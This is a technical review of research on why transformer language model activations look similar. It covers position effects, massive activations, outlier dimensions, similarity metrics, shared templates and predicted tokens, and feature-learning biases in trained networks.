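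Many recent models use rotary encoding. Before attention compares two vectors, this encoding rotates each one by angles that depend on its token's position, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the tokens. Activations in these models still come to differ by absolute position.

A token's position affects its activations partly because the token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with weights that sum to 1. If all the attention scores were equal, the second token would give the first a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth would give it 1/100. The first token would therefore contribute much more to the activations of early tokens than to those of late ones.

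Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of averaging to follow this process in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They trained versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different position encodings. After the first layer, only the first four or so positions had clearly distinct average activations. By layer 7, all positions did, even in the version without position encoding.

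Information about position seems to spread from the first few tokens. In the rotary version, Dong and colleagues removed the position-specific part of the first four tokens during attention. The average activations of tokens beyond position 256 then had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the original ones. Removing the same part from tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99. However, removing the first four tokens' entire average activation, including the mean common to all positions, left it at 0.85. Some of the damage in the first test may therefore come from making these tokens resemble ordinary ones, not just from deleting information.

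Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured the effect of absolute position on attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They first predicted attention from the distance between two tokens, with a separate parameter for each distance, and then added the tokens' absolute positions. In the attention heads with the largest effect, absolute positions explained an additional 5% of the variance in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. The average effect was about four times as large for the first five tokens as for the next seven, and small beyond the first 25.

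These figures describe attention rather than the similarity of activations, but they suggest position matters most in short texts. Acevedo and colleagues studied grammar using sentences of 6 to 10 words, which lie entirely within the first 25 tokens or so.

Ruscio and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the changing number of tokens over which attention weights sum to 1, and partly to position information already in the activations. The share attributed to position information stayed between 50 and 70% in Llama and between 15 and 30% in Qwen, without a strong trend. In Mistral, it grew from about 50% at the first layer to 85–90% by layer 25 of 32. This split is uncertain because their formula uses attention scores from before the weights are made to sum to 1, and within a layer, the number of tokens in the sum cannot affect those scores.

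### Subject matter

The subject of a text usually stays the same for many sentences, so it should make activations similar even when the tokens are far apart. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and measured how long activations stay aligned with a feature's direction after the feature has been active. If $p_j^{(t)}$ is the component of the activation at token *t* along the direction of feature *j*, persistence after τ tokens is

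$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\,\big|\,j\text{ active at }t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\,\big|\,j\text{ active at }t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

The measure is 1 if the whole increase remains and 0 if the component has returned to its average. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents, so that each sentence was coherent but did not follow from the one before it.

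Persistence fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the shuffled ones. At these rates, the increase after 64 tokens is 26% of the increase after one token in a natural document, and 2 to 3% in a shuffled one. Activations therefore share something across a document that they do not share across unrelated sentences. This may be the subject, but style and repeated names would have the same effect.

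Luo and colleagues then built an autoencoder that retains information from earlier tokens. Each feature has an activation $a_j^{(t)}$ at the current token and a state $h_j^{(t)}$, which is a running average. Each new token moves the state part of the way towards the current activation:

$$h_j^{(t)}=h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\big(a_j^{(t)}-h_j^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The autoencoder learns a separate λ for every feature. A feature with λ near 0 follows the current token, while one with λ near 1 changes slowly. The researchers call the 1% of features with the highest λ "slow".

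To see whether slow features track subject matter, they joined four sentences from exam questions on biology, physics, business ethics and government. They ran the result through Gemma-2-2B, subtracted the mean, and compared the tokens at layer 12 by cosine similarity.

| Slow features | Within a subject | Across subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the current token | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
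| Running state | Positive | Negative | 0.57 |

Both rows describe the autoencoder's features, not the model's activations, so the low figures in the first row do not show that subject matter has little effect on the model's activations at single tokens.

The large difference in the second row is not clear evidence of an effect of subject matter either, because a running average makes nearby tokens similar whatever the text is about. If a feature's activations were random from token to token and λ were 0.9, its states would have a correlation of 0.59 at a distance of 5 tokens and 0.35 at a distance of 10. The slow features that Luo and colleagues list for this model have λ between 0.77 and 0.92. Each subject is also covered in only one sentence, so two tokens on the same subject are always close together. Placing a physics sentence between two biology sentences would separate the effect of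 subject from that of distance.

A test with more sequences provides better evidence. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the subject of each token and tested it on documents it had not seen. A small set of the slowest features did nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels, and much better than random or fast features. Since the test documents were new, the slow features must have contained information about subject that applies across documents.

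The slower features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and the faster ones at nouns. This may affect studies that read activations at a sentence's final full stop, because those activations may reflect the subject matter of the preceding text as well as the token itself.

### Massive activations

In many language models, the first token's activation becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Most of the increase is in a few coordinates, and researchers call these extreme values massive activations. They can also occur in other tokens with little meaning.

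In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the increase to one early layer in each of ten models, including layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Before a vector enters the MLP, the model normalizes its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. At this layer, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large weights, so the multiplication enlarges it more than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP then amplifies it much further, and the model adds the result to the running vector, which carries it to later layers.

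Removing the normalization in Qwen3-4B made the massive activation smaller but did not eliminate it. When the MLP was removed, a large activation still appeared in the intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. The MLP therefore seems to sustain the massive activation, while the normalization mainly affects its size. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in each model, one fixed coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether a massive activation appears.

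From this layer on, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction whatever the input. This is expected in models that start every text with the same marker, such as Llama, because the marker can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in every text at each layer. Qwen3-4B adds no marker, but Shi and colleagues still found nearly the same direction for different first tokens. This happens because the vector the model adds is much larger than the activations it is added to. For example, adding the same vector of length 300 to two unrelated vectors of length 1 raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.99999.

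Activations with such a high cosine can still carry the identity of the first token, and later layers can use the small differences between them. In Qwen2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found attention heads at layer 5 that attend almost entirely to the first token. For one head, the identity of that token explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output.

Massive activations can also distort comparisons of whole sentences. If a researcher averages 20 token vectors, one of length 300 and 19 unrelated ones of length 1, the large vector contributes a length of 15 to the average and the others together contribute about 0.2. Any two sentences averaged this way then have a cosine above 0.999. Studies that use only the last few tokens usually avoid this problem, and Song and Zhong left out the first token for a similar reason.

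The Llama 2 figures may still partly reflect massive activations. On web text, the relative size of the position part jumps from 0.038 to 0.146 between the first two reported values and then hardly changes. Almost all of the position part's squared length also lies along one direction. Massive activations at tokens other than the first would produce this pattern, since they arise in one early layer and then persist.

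### One oversized coordinate

Outlier dimensions are a related problem that affects ordinary tokens too. *All Bark and No Bite* shows their effect by splitting the cosine into one term for each coordinate:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\sum_i\frac{u_i v_i}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}$$

In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a 2019 model whose activations have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the last layer, one such coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that both have the value 180 in that coordinate have a cosine of about 0.99, even if they are unrelated in every other coordinate.

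An outlier dimension can also change which vectors are most similar. In this example, **x** and **z** are identical except in the first coordinate, while **x** and **y** are alike only in that coordinate.

| Vector | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 20 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **y** | 20 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **z** | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The cosine similarity is 0.99 between **x** and **y** but 0.94 between **x** and **z**. Without the first coordinate, these values would be 0 and 1, respectively.

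*All Bark and No Bite* compared the cosines of many token pairs before and after removing the coordinates that contribute most to them. At the input, removing one coordinate hardly changed the cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines after removing one coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines after removing three coordinates explained 23%. The dominant coordinates also correlate strongly with absolute position and punctuation, so a high cosine in these upper layers may reflect position or punctuation rather than meaning.

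### Mean subtraction, rescaling and ranks

Suppose the first coordinate in the example has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 over a large set of texts, while the others each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The possible remedies then give these similarities.

| Treatment | **x** and **y** | **x** and **z** |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Mean subtraction | 0.82 | −0.77 |
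| Mean subtraction and rescaling | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Rank correlation of the original vectors | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Mean subtraction alone makes the comparison worse here. It works well if the oversized coordinate is nearly constant, but not if it also varies a lot. Mean subtraction forces the average cosine towards zero, so a low average afterwards doesn't show that the problem is gone. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), for example, the average cosine between cluster centroids in Pythia-160M fell from 0.362 to 0.002, but a few coordinates could still dominate the cosine for individual pairs.

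Rescaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all coordinates have equal variance. In *All Bark and No Bite*, mean subtraction and rescaling made cosines match human judgments of word similarity more closely and removed the apparent decline in the upper layers. This suggests that much of the decline came from the measure rather than the models.

Rescaling, however, treats all variation as equally important. It enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise and shrinks those whose variation is meaningful, such as the Pythia coordinates that distinguish nouns from verbs in Houghton and colleagues' study.

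Massive activations can also make rescaling misleading. If one token in 512 has a value of 5,000 in some coordinate and the others vary by about 1, the standard deviation is about 221. Dividing by it leaves almost no variation among the ordinary tokens in that coordinate. Researchers can avoid this by removing the first token, and any others with massive activations, before computing the standard deviations.

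Even when rescaling works, the resulting cosines may be hard to tell apart. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that they concentrate near zero as the number of dimensions grows. For random vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates, the standard deviation of the cosine is only about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance. Real activations have fewer independent directions, so their cosines vary more.

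Rank-based measures, such as the one Papadimitriou and Prince used for word embeddings, compare only the order of the coordinates within each vector. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that rank-based measures outperform cosine on text encoders whose vectors all lie close together. Measures based on the sum of absolute differences, which give large differences less weight than squared distances do, also outperform cosine on these encoders. But rank-based measures ignore the magnitude of the coordinates and lose any information it carries. In the example, **x** and **z** have a rank correlation of 1 although their first coordinates are 20 and 5.

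Correcting the similarity scores instead of the vectors doesn't solve the problem. A common correction subtracts the average cosine *b* of random pairs from each cosine *s* and divides the result by 1 − *b*. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this change is linear, so it leaves every correlation between similarity tables unchanged. The study therefore reports each model's average cosine and separately treats the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which has an average of 0.997.

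Researchers could also delete the outlier dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* gives some support for this. It found, by setting coordinates to zero, that those that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the models' predictions. But they may still contribute, since *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found that outlier dimensions in many models help to predict frequent tokens. Two late activations may therefore be similar in these coordinates because the model predicts a common word such as "the" after both texts. Deleting or shrinking them would hide that similarity.

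## Prompts that share a template, a task or a next token

Two prompts may have similar activations at their last token because they share the same wording, require the same task, or are likely to be followed by the same token. These features usually occur together. For example, two prompts that begin "The name of the father of" share most of their words, require naming a father, and are likely to continue with a man's first name.

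### Four templates and thousands of people

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used prompts of this kind to test whether a model's activations differ when it makes up an answer. They inserted people's names into four templates: "The name of the father of … is", the same sentence with "mother" or "spouse", and "The birth date of … is". They ran the resulting 12,293 prompts through LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

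They called a correct answer a factual association. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called the answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is probably relying on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it answers "Portland" for someone it has learned nothing about, the name probably had little effect on the answer.

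The table gives the average cosine similarity between last-token activations within each category in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

| Category | Prompts | Early layers | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual association | 3,506 | about 0.9 | about 0.2 |
| Associated hallucination | 1,406 | about 0.9 | about 0.2 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 7,381 | about 0.9 | about 0.5 |

Cheang and colleagues explain the difference with an account of factual recall by Geva and colleagues (2023). Early layers collect information about the person at the tokens of the name. In the middle layers, attention moves this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract the answer from it. Before the transfer, the last-token activations mostly reflect the template, so they are similar. Information about different people then pushes them in different directions. If little information arrives, the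 template keeps them similar.

Other measurements fit this account. In the middle layers, attention added a larger vector from the name to the last token for correct answers and associated hallucinations than for unassociated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations were also more common for obscure people, making up 94% of answers about people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 34% of answers about those with the most.

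To see how large the effect is, suppose, as earlier for the common mean vector, that the parts specific to each person are equally long, unrelated to each other and at right angles to the part that all the prompts share. The average cosine is then the fraction of an activation's squared length that comes from the shared part. At a cosine of 0.9, the specific part's squared length is one ninth of the shared part's. At 0.5 the two are equal, and at 0.2 the specific part's is four times as large.

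### What else the cosines could reflect

The template may not account for all of the shared part. The prompts also all end in "is", and the cosines may include the common mean vector, which raises the similarity of every pair. Comparing the prompts with unrelated sentences ending in "is" would show how much of the 0.9 the template explains. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 is better evidence because both figures come from the same layer of the same model.

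However, the gap could partly depend on how often each category uses each template, because each average pools all four. If a category uses them equally, 25% of its pairs share a template, but if 80% of its prompts use one template and the rest are split evenly among the others, 65% of its pairs do. With a cosine of 0.6 for pairs that share a template and 0.1 for other pairs, the averages would be about 0.23 and 0.43, even if information about the person had the same effect in both categories. Calculating the averages separately for each template would remove this problem.

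Some of the result is also unsurprising because the labelling rule sorts wrong answers by how much they depend on attention to the name. This circularity affects correct answers less. Cheang and colleagues did not select them for strong dependence on the name, since some must fall below their own average, yet their cosine also dropped to about 0.2.

The predicted token is a more serious alternative explanation for similarity in the late layers. Cheang and colleagues found that the model spreads its probability over many possible answers in unassociated hallucinations and concentrates it on a few in the other two categories. A model that knows nothing about two people may predict similar lists of common first names for their fathers. The activations could then be similar because of the shared prediction, not because the wording still has a direct effect. To help separate these causes, researchers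 could use the same templates to compare unrelated people whose fathers share a first name, and therefore a next token, with people whose fathers have different first names.

Whether an answer is true seems to have little effect on how similar activations are. The activations for correct answers and associated hallucinations overlap almost completely, with a silhouette score of 0.002, compared with 0.397 for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations. A classifier given the last token's final-layer activation could still partly distinguish correct answers from associated hallucinations, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random pair correctly) of 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

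### Three dice and three Markov chains

A task is easier to separate from wording in artificial data. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that each follow one of several tasks. The model isn't told which task it is and has to infer it from the sequence. In the dice experiment, a task is a loaded die and the tokens are its rolls. In the Markov experiment, a task is a table that gives the probability of moving from each of six tokens to the next. In the linear regression experiment, a task is a set of weights that connects the inputs and outputs in the sequence.

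With three tasks and six possible tokens, there are 18 combinations of task and current token. Let **h** be an activation at a given layer and position, **h̄** the average over all sequences, and **h̄**₍z,a₎ the average over sequences with task *z* and current token *a*. The residual variance ratio is the share of the variation that task and token leave unexplained:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{z,a}|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}|^2}$$

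It is 0 if task and token completely determine the activation, and 1 if they have no effect. Yan and colleagues also measured the interaction between task and token, as a share of the variation the two explain together. The table gives both figures for the last position of the sequence.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, unexplained | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
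| Markov, unexplained | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Dice, interaction | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov, interaction | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

In the 16-layer regression model, the unexplained share was between 0.040 and 0.084 in the layers reported. This share can be converted into distances, because the average squared distance between two random members of a group is twice the group's variance. At a share of 0.005, two activations with the same task and token are typically about 7% as far apart as two random activations.

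The ratio is higher near the start of a sequence and falls as the context grows. This is expected, since two rolls are too few to tell which of three dice produced them. Until the task is clear, activations for the same task also vary with how much evidence for it the tokens so far provide.

### Output scores take over

The growing interaction in the Markov experiment may come from the next-token prediction. The probabilities for the next roll of a die depend only on which die it is. In a Markov chain, the next-token probabilities depend on the combination of task and current token, so activations that represent them will usually contain an interaction.

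To test this, Yan and colleagues used regression to predict the Markov model's activations from the task, the current token and the model's output scores for the six possible next tokens. They report a partial *R*² for each predictor, which is the share of the variance left over by the other two predictors that it explains:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{all}}-R^2_{\text{others}}}{1-R^2_{\text{others}}}$$

| Predictor | Layers 0–1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
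|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.03–0.05 | about 0.70 | about 0.42 |
| Current token | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | about 0.73 |
| Output scores | 0.04–0.05 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The task has its largest separate effect in layers 2 and 3, and the output scores have theirs in the last layer. But a partial *R*² can be high even if a predictor explains little of the total variance. The task, the output scores and the current token together explain 92 to 97% of the variance at every layer. In the last layer, the output scores add 18 to 49 percentage points to what the other two explain, the current token adds 8 to 22, and the task adds only 2 to 6. This small contribution doesn't mean that the task's influence has disappeared, since the output scores depend on the task.

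Some of the effect in late layers is automatic, because the model computes its output scores from the last layer's activation. The rise at layer 2 is more informative because it suggests that the activations start to reflect the prediction well before the model has to produce it.

Whether task and token explain nearly all of the variance also depends on the data. Yan and colleagues trained another model on random tokens with a string of matching brackets hidden among them. Where the next bracket had to match a distant one, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance. Using the entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained. Ordinary text often requires distant information too, so two prompts with the same task and last token need not have nearly identical activations in a language model.

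### Word tasks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues then looked for similar effects in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks such as translating English words into French, giving antonyms and forming the past tense. Each prompt contains 20 worked examples, such as "hot: cold", followed by a new word and a colon. All prompts therefore have the same layout and the same last token, the colon, where they read the activation.

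For each of 12 tasks, they averaged the activations of 100 prompts. They then measured how much of the deviation of new prompts' activations from the overall mean lay in the space spanned by the 12 averages. This share peaked at 0.51 to 0.70, between 41% and 71% of the way through the models, and fell towards the output.

The researchers also tried to identify the task by comparing each activation with the average activation for each of five tasks. Accuracy was 18 to 32% after one example (chance is 20%) and at least 97% after four. The prompts already share their layout and last token after one example, so these features cannot explain why activations group by task after four.

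Shared input words are also an unlikely explanation. Yan and colleagues created unnatural variants of the tasks, in which the answer was, for example, the first letter of the input word or the usual answer spelled backwards. At the layer where the original tasks did best, the share for these variants was at most 0.12 in 11 of the 12 models. It was 0.41 in Gemma-3-4B, but ordinary prose scored 0.38 in that model, apparently because its activations have a large component in common whatever the input.

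The language of the answers remains a possible confound. A prompt for English-to-French translation contains 20 French words and makes another one likely to come next, so its activation could reflect French instead of the translation task. Prompts that pair French words with their French antonyms would share the language but not the task, so comparing them with the translation prompts would show how much each contributes.

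### Colours, shapes and labels

Inputs that share a meaning often share a next token, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes their activations similar. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) constructs three artificial languages in which inputs can share part of their meaning but have different next tokens.

In the simplest language, an input consists of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". The model must predict one label, here "red-circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and there are 800 inputs in total. Each label is a separate token, so "red-circle" contains no information about its relation to "red-square".

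Zhao and colleagues compared the last-layer activations with two ideal similarity tables. In the semantic table, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share. In the label table, similarity depends only on whether the inputs have the same next token.

| Compared with | Semantic table | Label table |
|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 2 | 1 |
| A red square | 1 | 0 |
| A blue circle | 1 | 0 |
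| A blue square | 0 | 0 |

The label table comes from the theory of neural collapse, which predicts that if a network trains for long enough on equally common labels, inputs with the same label end up with identical activations, and all the labels end up equally far apart. A red circle would then be no closer to a red square than to a blue square.

The researchers used RSA to correlate each table with the dot products of the activations at many points in training. The correlation with the semantic table rose early, reaching almost 1 in some models, and then fell, while the correlation with the label table kept rising. In the largest model, with 8 layers and 64-dimensional vectors, the semantic pattern was clear after 30 passes through the data and had weakened after 10,000. Larger models matched the semantic table better early on and the label table better at the end, so the early pattern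 isn't caused by too little capacity to separate the labels.

The two correlations are not independent, because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. If the eight labels are equally common, the tables themselves correlate at about 0.71, so even a completely collapsed model would score about 0.71 on the semantic table. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Pairs that shared an attribute were again more similar than pairs that shared none, and this difference grew early in training and shrank later.

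Shared words could also contribute to the semantic pattern. Each colour and shape has three variants, such as dark red, light red and medium red, so two red inputs have the same colour word about a third of the time. But the semantic table has the same value whether or not the exact words match, so a correlation close to 1 means that shared words can have little additional effect.

### Why the meaning comes first

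A simplified model may explain why the semantic pattern appears before the label pattern. The model has no attention. It adds up a vector for each feature of the input, scales the sum to a fixed length and predicts the label. Training on a red circle changes the vector for "red", which also moves the sum for every red square in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions at the start of training, the first update shifts similarities towards the semantic table. They also prove that similarities match the label table if training reaches the best possible solution. Without the scaling step, the model keeps the semantic pattern.

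The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the next word depends on the classes of the subject and verb, and some classes are much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a grammatical tree, and the next word must have the same category as an earlier word, which is determined by its position in the tree. The semantic pattern again peaked early and then weakened. In the language with the tree, it remained faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in models with short activation vectors.

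The design provides good evidence that shared meaning can make activations similar without a shared next token. It cannot show that a shared next token can do so without shared meaning, because inputs with the same next token always share the relevant meaning. A language in which red circles and blue squares had the same label would make it possible to test this.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times and so may never reach the stage at which the labels dominate. Most of the changes described here happen over training rather than across layers. When Zhao and colleagues compared layers, the match with the label table was generally strongest near the output, but for the two more complex languages, the upper layers often had a strong semantic pattern too. They leave a detailed study of layers to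 later work.

### Predicted tokens in the late layers of large models

There are good reasons to expect late layers to group texts by predicted token, but the evidence from large models is mostly indirect. One reason is the training objective. A model scores each possible next token *x* by the dot product of its final activation **h** with an output vector **v**ₓ. If *y* is the token that actually follows, the change in **h** that most quickly reduces the training loss is in the direction

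$$\mathbf{v}_y-\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{v}_x$$

where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for *x*. Every context followed by *y* therefore gets a push towards the same vector. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) shows that this objective has the same form as contrastive learning, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart. In its tests, hidden states also predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately than vectors built from the model's attention values.

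At the last layer, two contexts that give every token exactly the same probability must have the same final activation, apart from anything the final normalization removes. This holds as long as the model's output vectors vary in every direction, which is possible because the vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of the activations. But two contexts that share only their most likely token can differ in all their other probabilities, and so their activations can differ too.

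In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) provide evidence about how early this preparation begins in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear map (plus a constant) that converts the activation into a form from which the next token can be predicted using the model's output vectors. With these maps, the model's eventual choice was the top candidate at about 20% of positions in the first layers, and at 35% by about a fifth of the way through the model. Without the maps, that choice could hardly be identified using the output vectors until the final layers.

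Lombardo and colleagues conclude that roughly the last fifth of the layers writes the chosen token in the direction of its output vector. Deeper models have hardly any more layers in this final phase, so the phase takes up a smaller share of their depth. Comparing models by relative depth could therefore miss where the phase begins.

If the activations for two contexts both gain a large component along the output vector for "Paris", their cosine similarity should rise. But Lombardo and colleagues measured how activations relate to the output and did not compare pairs of contexts. Other parts of the activations could be large enough to hide the effect.

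An older result from Mistral-7B has a similar limitation. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the output vectors directly to the last token of factual prompts. This gave meaningless tokens at layer 2, some words for the prompt's relation at layers 7 and 16, and the correct answer at layer 27. Layer 2 may still contain useful information, since Lombardo and colleagues found that predictions in early layers become readable after translation.

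The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Yan and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say certain statements, gives Yes or No answers that fit one of five personas, and ends with a new, unanswered statement. The researchers tracked the activations for 12 of these final statements under a psychopathic persona, increasing the number of answered examples from 0 to 128. At layer 12, all 12 activations moved towards the same point. At layer 32, the last layer, the activations for statements this persona would deny separated from the rest along the direction of the upcoming answer.

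This pattern is consistent with grouping by predicted token, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of 12 statements, with one persona and two possible answers. The grouping could also reflect content, since the statements a psychopath would deny differ in content from those one would accept. Yan and colleagues ran every statement with all five personas, so the same statement sometimes calls for Yes and sometimes for No. Comparing these cases would hold the statement's content constant.

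At the last layer, the activations were still much closer to the average for the correct persona than to the averages for the other personas. Both the persona and the upcoming answer therefore affected how similar the activations were.

By contrast, in the study by Scott and colleagues, activations for two uses of an ambiguous word became more alike in late layers, even though the predictions differed most there. The common mean vector may account for some of this increase in similarity.

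Researchers nevertheless sometimes build into their methods the idea that late-layer activations reflect the predicted next token. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to label clusters of activations, and prompts it to rely heavily on predicted next tokens for layers at least 70% of the way through a network. The paper notes that this is an instruction in the prompt, not a measured property of those layers.

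Researchers could directly estimate the effects of wording and next token at every layer by using a factorial design with many sets of prompts. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris" but end in different words, while "The Colosseum is in the city of" shares its wording with the first prompt but leads to "Rome". The subjects of the first two prompts are both related to Paris, so the design would also need pairs with unrelated subjects, such as a date and a street address that both continue with "12".

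## Networks trained to use two features equally

A factorial design can show how much a shared feature raises similarity, but not how much the model relies on that feature. To compare the two, researchers need a network in which they already know how much each feature matters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) built such networks by training them to report several features of the same input. Two features that mattered equally to the task could still have very different effects on the activations.

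### An easy feature and a hard one

The simplest of these networks has four hidden layers and no attention. Its input is a list of 32 zeros and ones (the paper's appendix gives 64). The easy feature is the value of a single input, *A*. The hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}}=A\qquad\qquad f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

If *W*, *Y* and *Z* are 1 and *X* is 0, the sum is 3, which is odd, so the hard feature is 1. Changing any one of the four inputs flips the hard feature, so it can't be predicted from only three of them. The remaining inputs are random, and the network has to learn to ignore them.

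The network has one output for each feature, so the task needs both equally. Each feature is 1 for half of the examples. The two depend on different inputs, so knowing one gives no information about the other. In the main experiments, the researchers copied *A* onto four inputs so that both features occupied the same number of inputs. The results were similar with a single copy.

After training, the network output the correct values of both features for new inputs. But the easy feature's value on its own explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature's value explained only around 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*).

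As with word and grammatical class, these shares of the variance determine the average similarities. If the rest of the variance is unrelated to either feature, two inputs that share only the easy feature have an average similarity of 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and two that share only the hard feature have an average of 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45. Someone looking only at these similarities would conclude that the network mainly used *A*.

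Keeping only the strongest directions of the activations has the same bias. When the researchers kept the top two, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

### Complexity and order of learning

The network learns the easy feature first, so that feature's larger share of the variance could come from its simplicity or from being learned earlier. To separate these causes, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

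Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. A simpler example is whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is 1. One method computes "*X* or *Y*" and "*X* and *Y*", then subtracts the second from the first. Another computes "*X* but not *Y*" and "*Y* but not *X*", then adds them. The activations reflect these intermediate steps, and a regression on the final answer captures only part of them.

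The researchers therefore also measured all the variance explained by the 16 combinations of *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together, but disappeared when it had learned the hard feature first. This suggests that learning order and the variety of methods together account for the gap. But the second measure overstates the variance due to the hard feature, because the 16 combinations also capture variation that does not help compute the sum. Even in an untrained network, they explain more variance than the easy feature.

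Common features also explained more variance than rare ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to more frequent training updates, but part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a fraction *p* of inputs and always shifts the activation by the same vector **d**, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)|**d**|². A feature present in 10% of inputs therefore has 36% (0.09/0.25) of the variance of one present in half of them, even if the network represents both equally strongly.

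### Output position and other effects in transformers

Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answers one after another. Each input was a string of 40 letters, and the model had to report eight features, each depending on a separate part of the string. The simplest features were whether the letters exactly matched a particular sequence, and the hardest was whether the number of matching letters was odd.

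| Property of a feature | Network without attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | Larger share | Larger share in the decoder, mixed results in the encoder |
| Learned earlier | Larger share | Weaker effect, clearest in the encoder |
| Reported earlier in the output | Not applicable | Larger share in the decoder, little effect in the encoder |
| More common | Larger share | Not reported |

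The researchers randomized the order of the answers, so the effect of output position does not come from putting simple features first. They measured each feature in the decoder at the position where the model reports it, so the measurements do not compare features within a single activation. A possible explanation for the position effect is that later activations also reflect the answers already written, so each new answer makes up a smaller part of the total.

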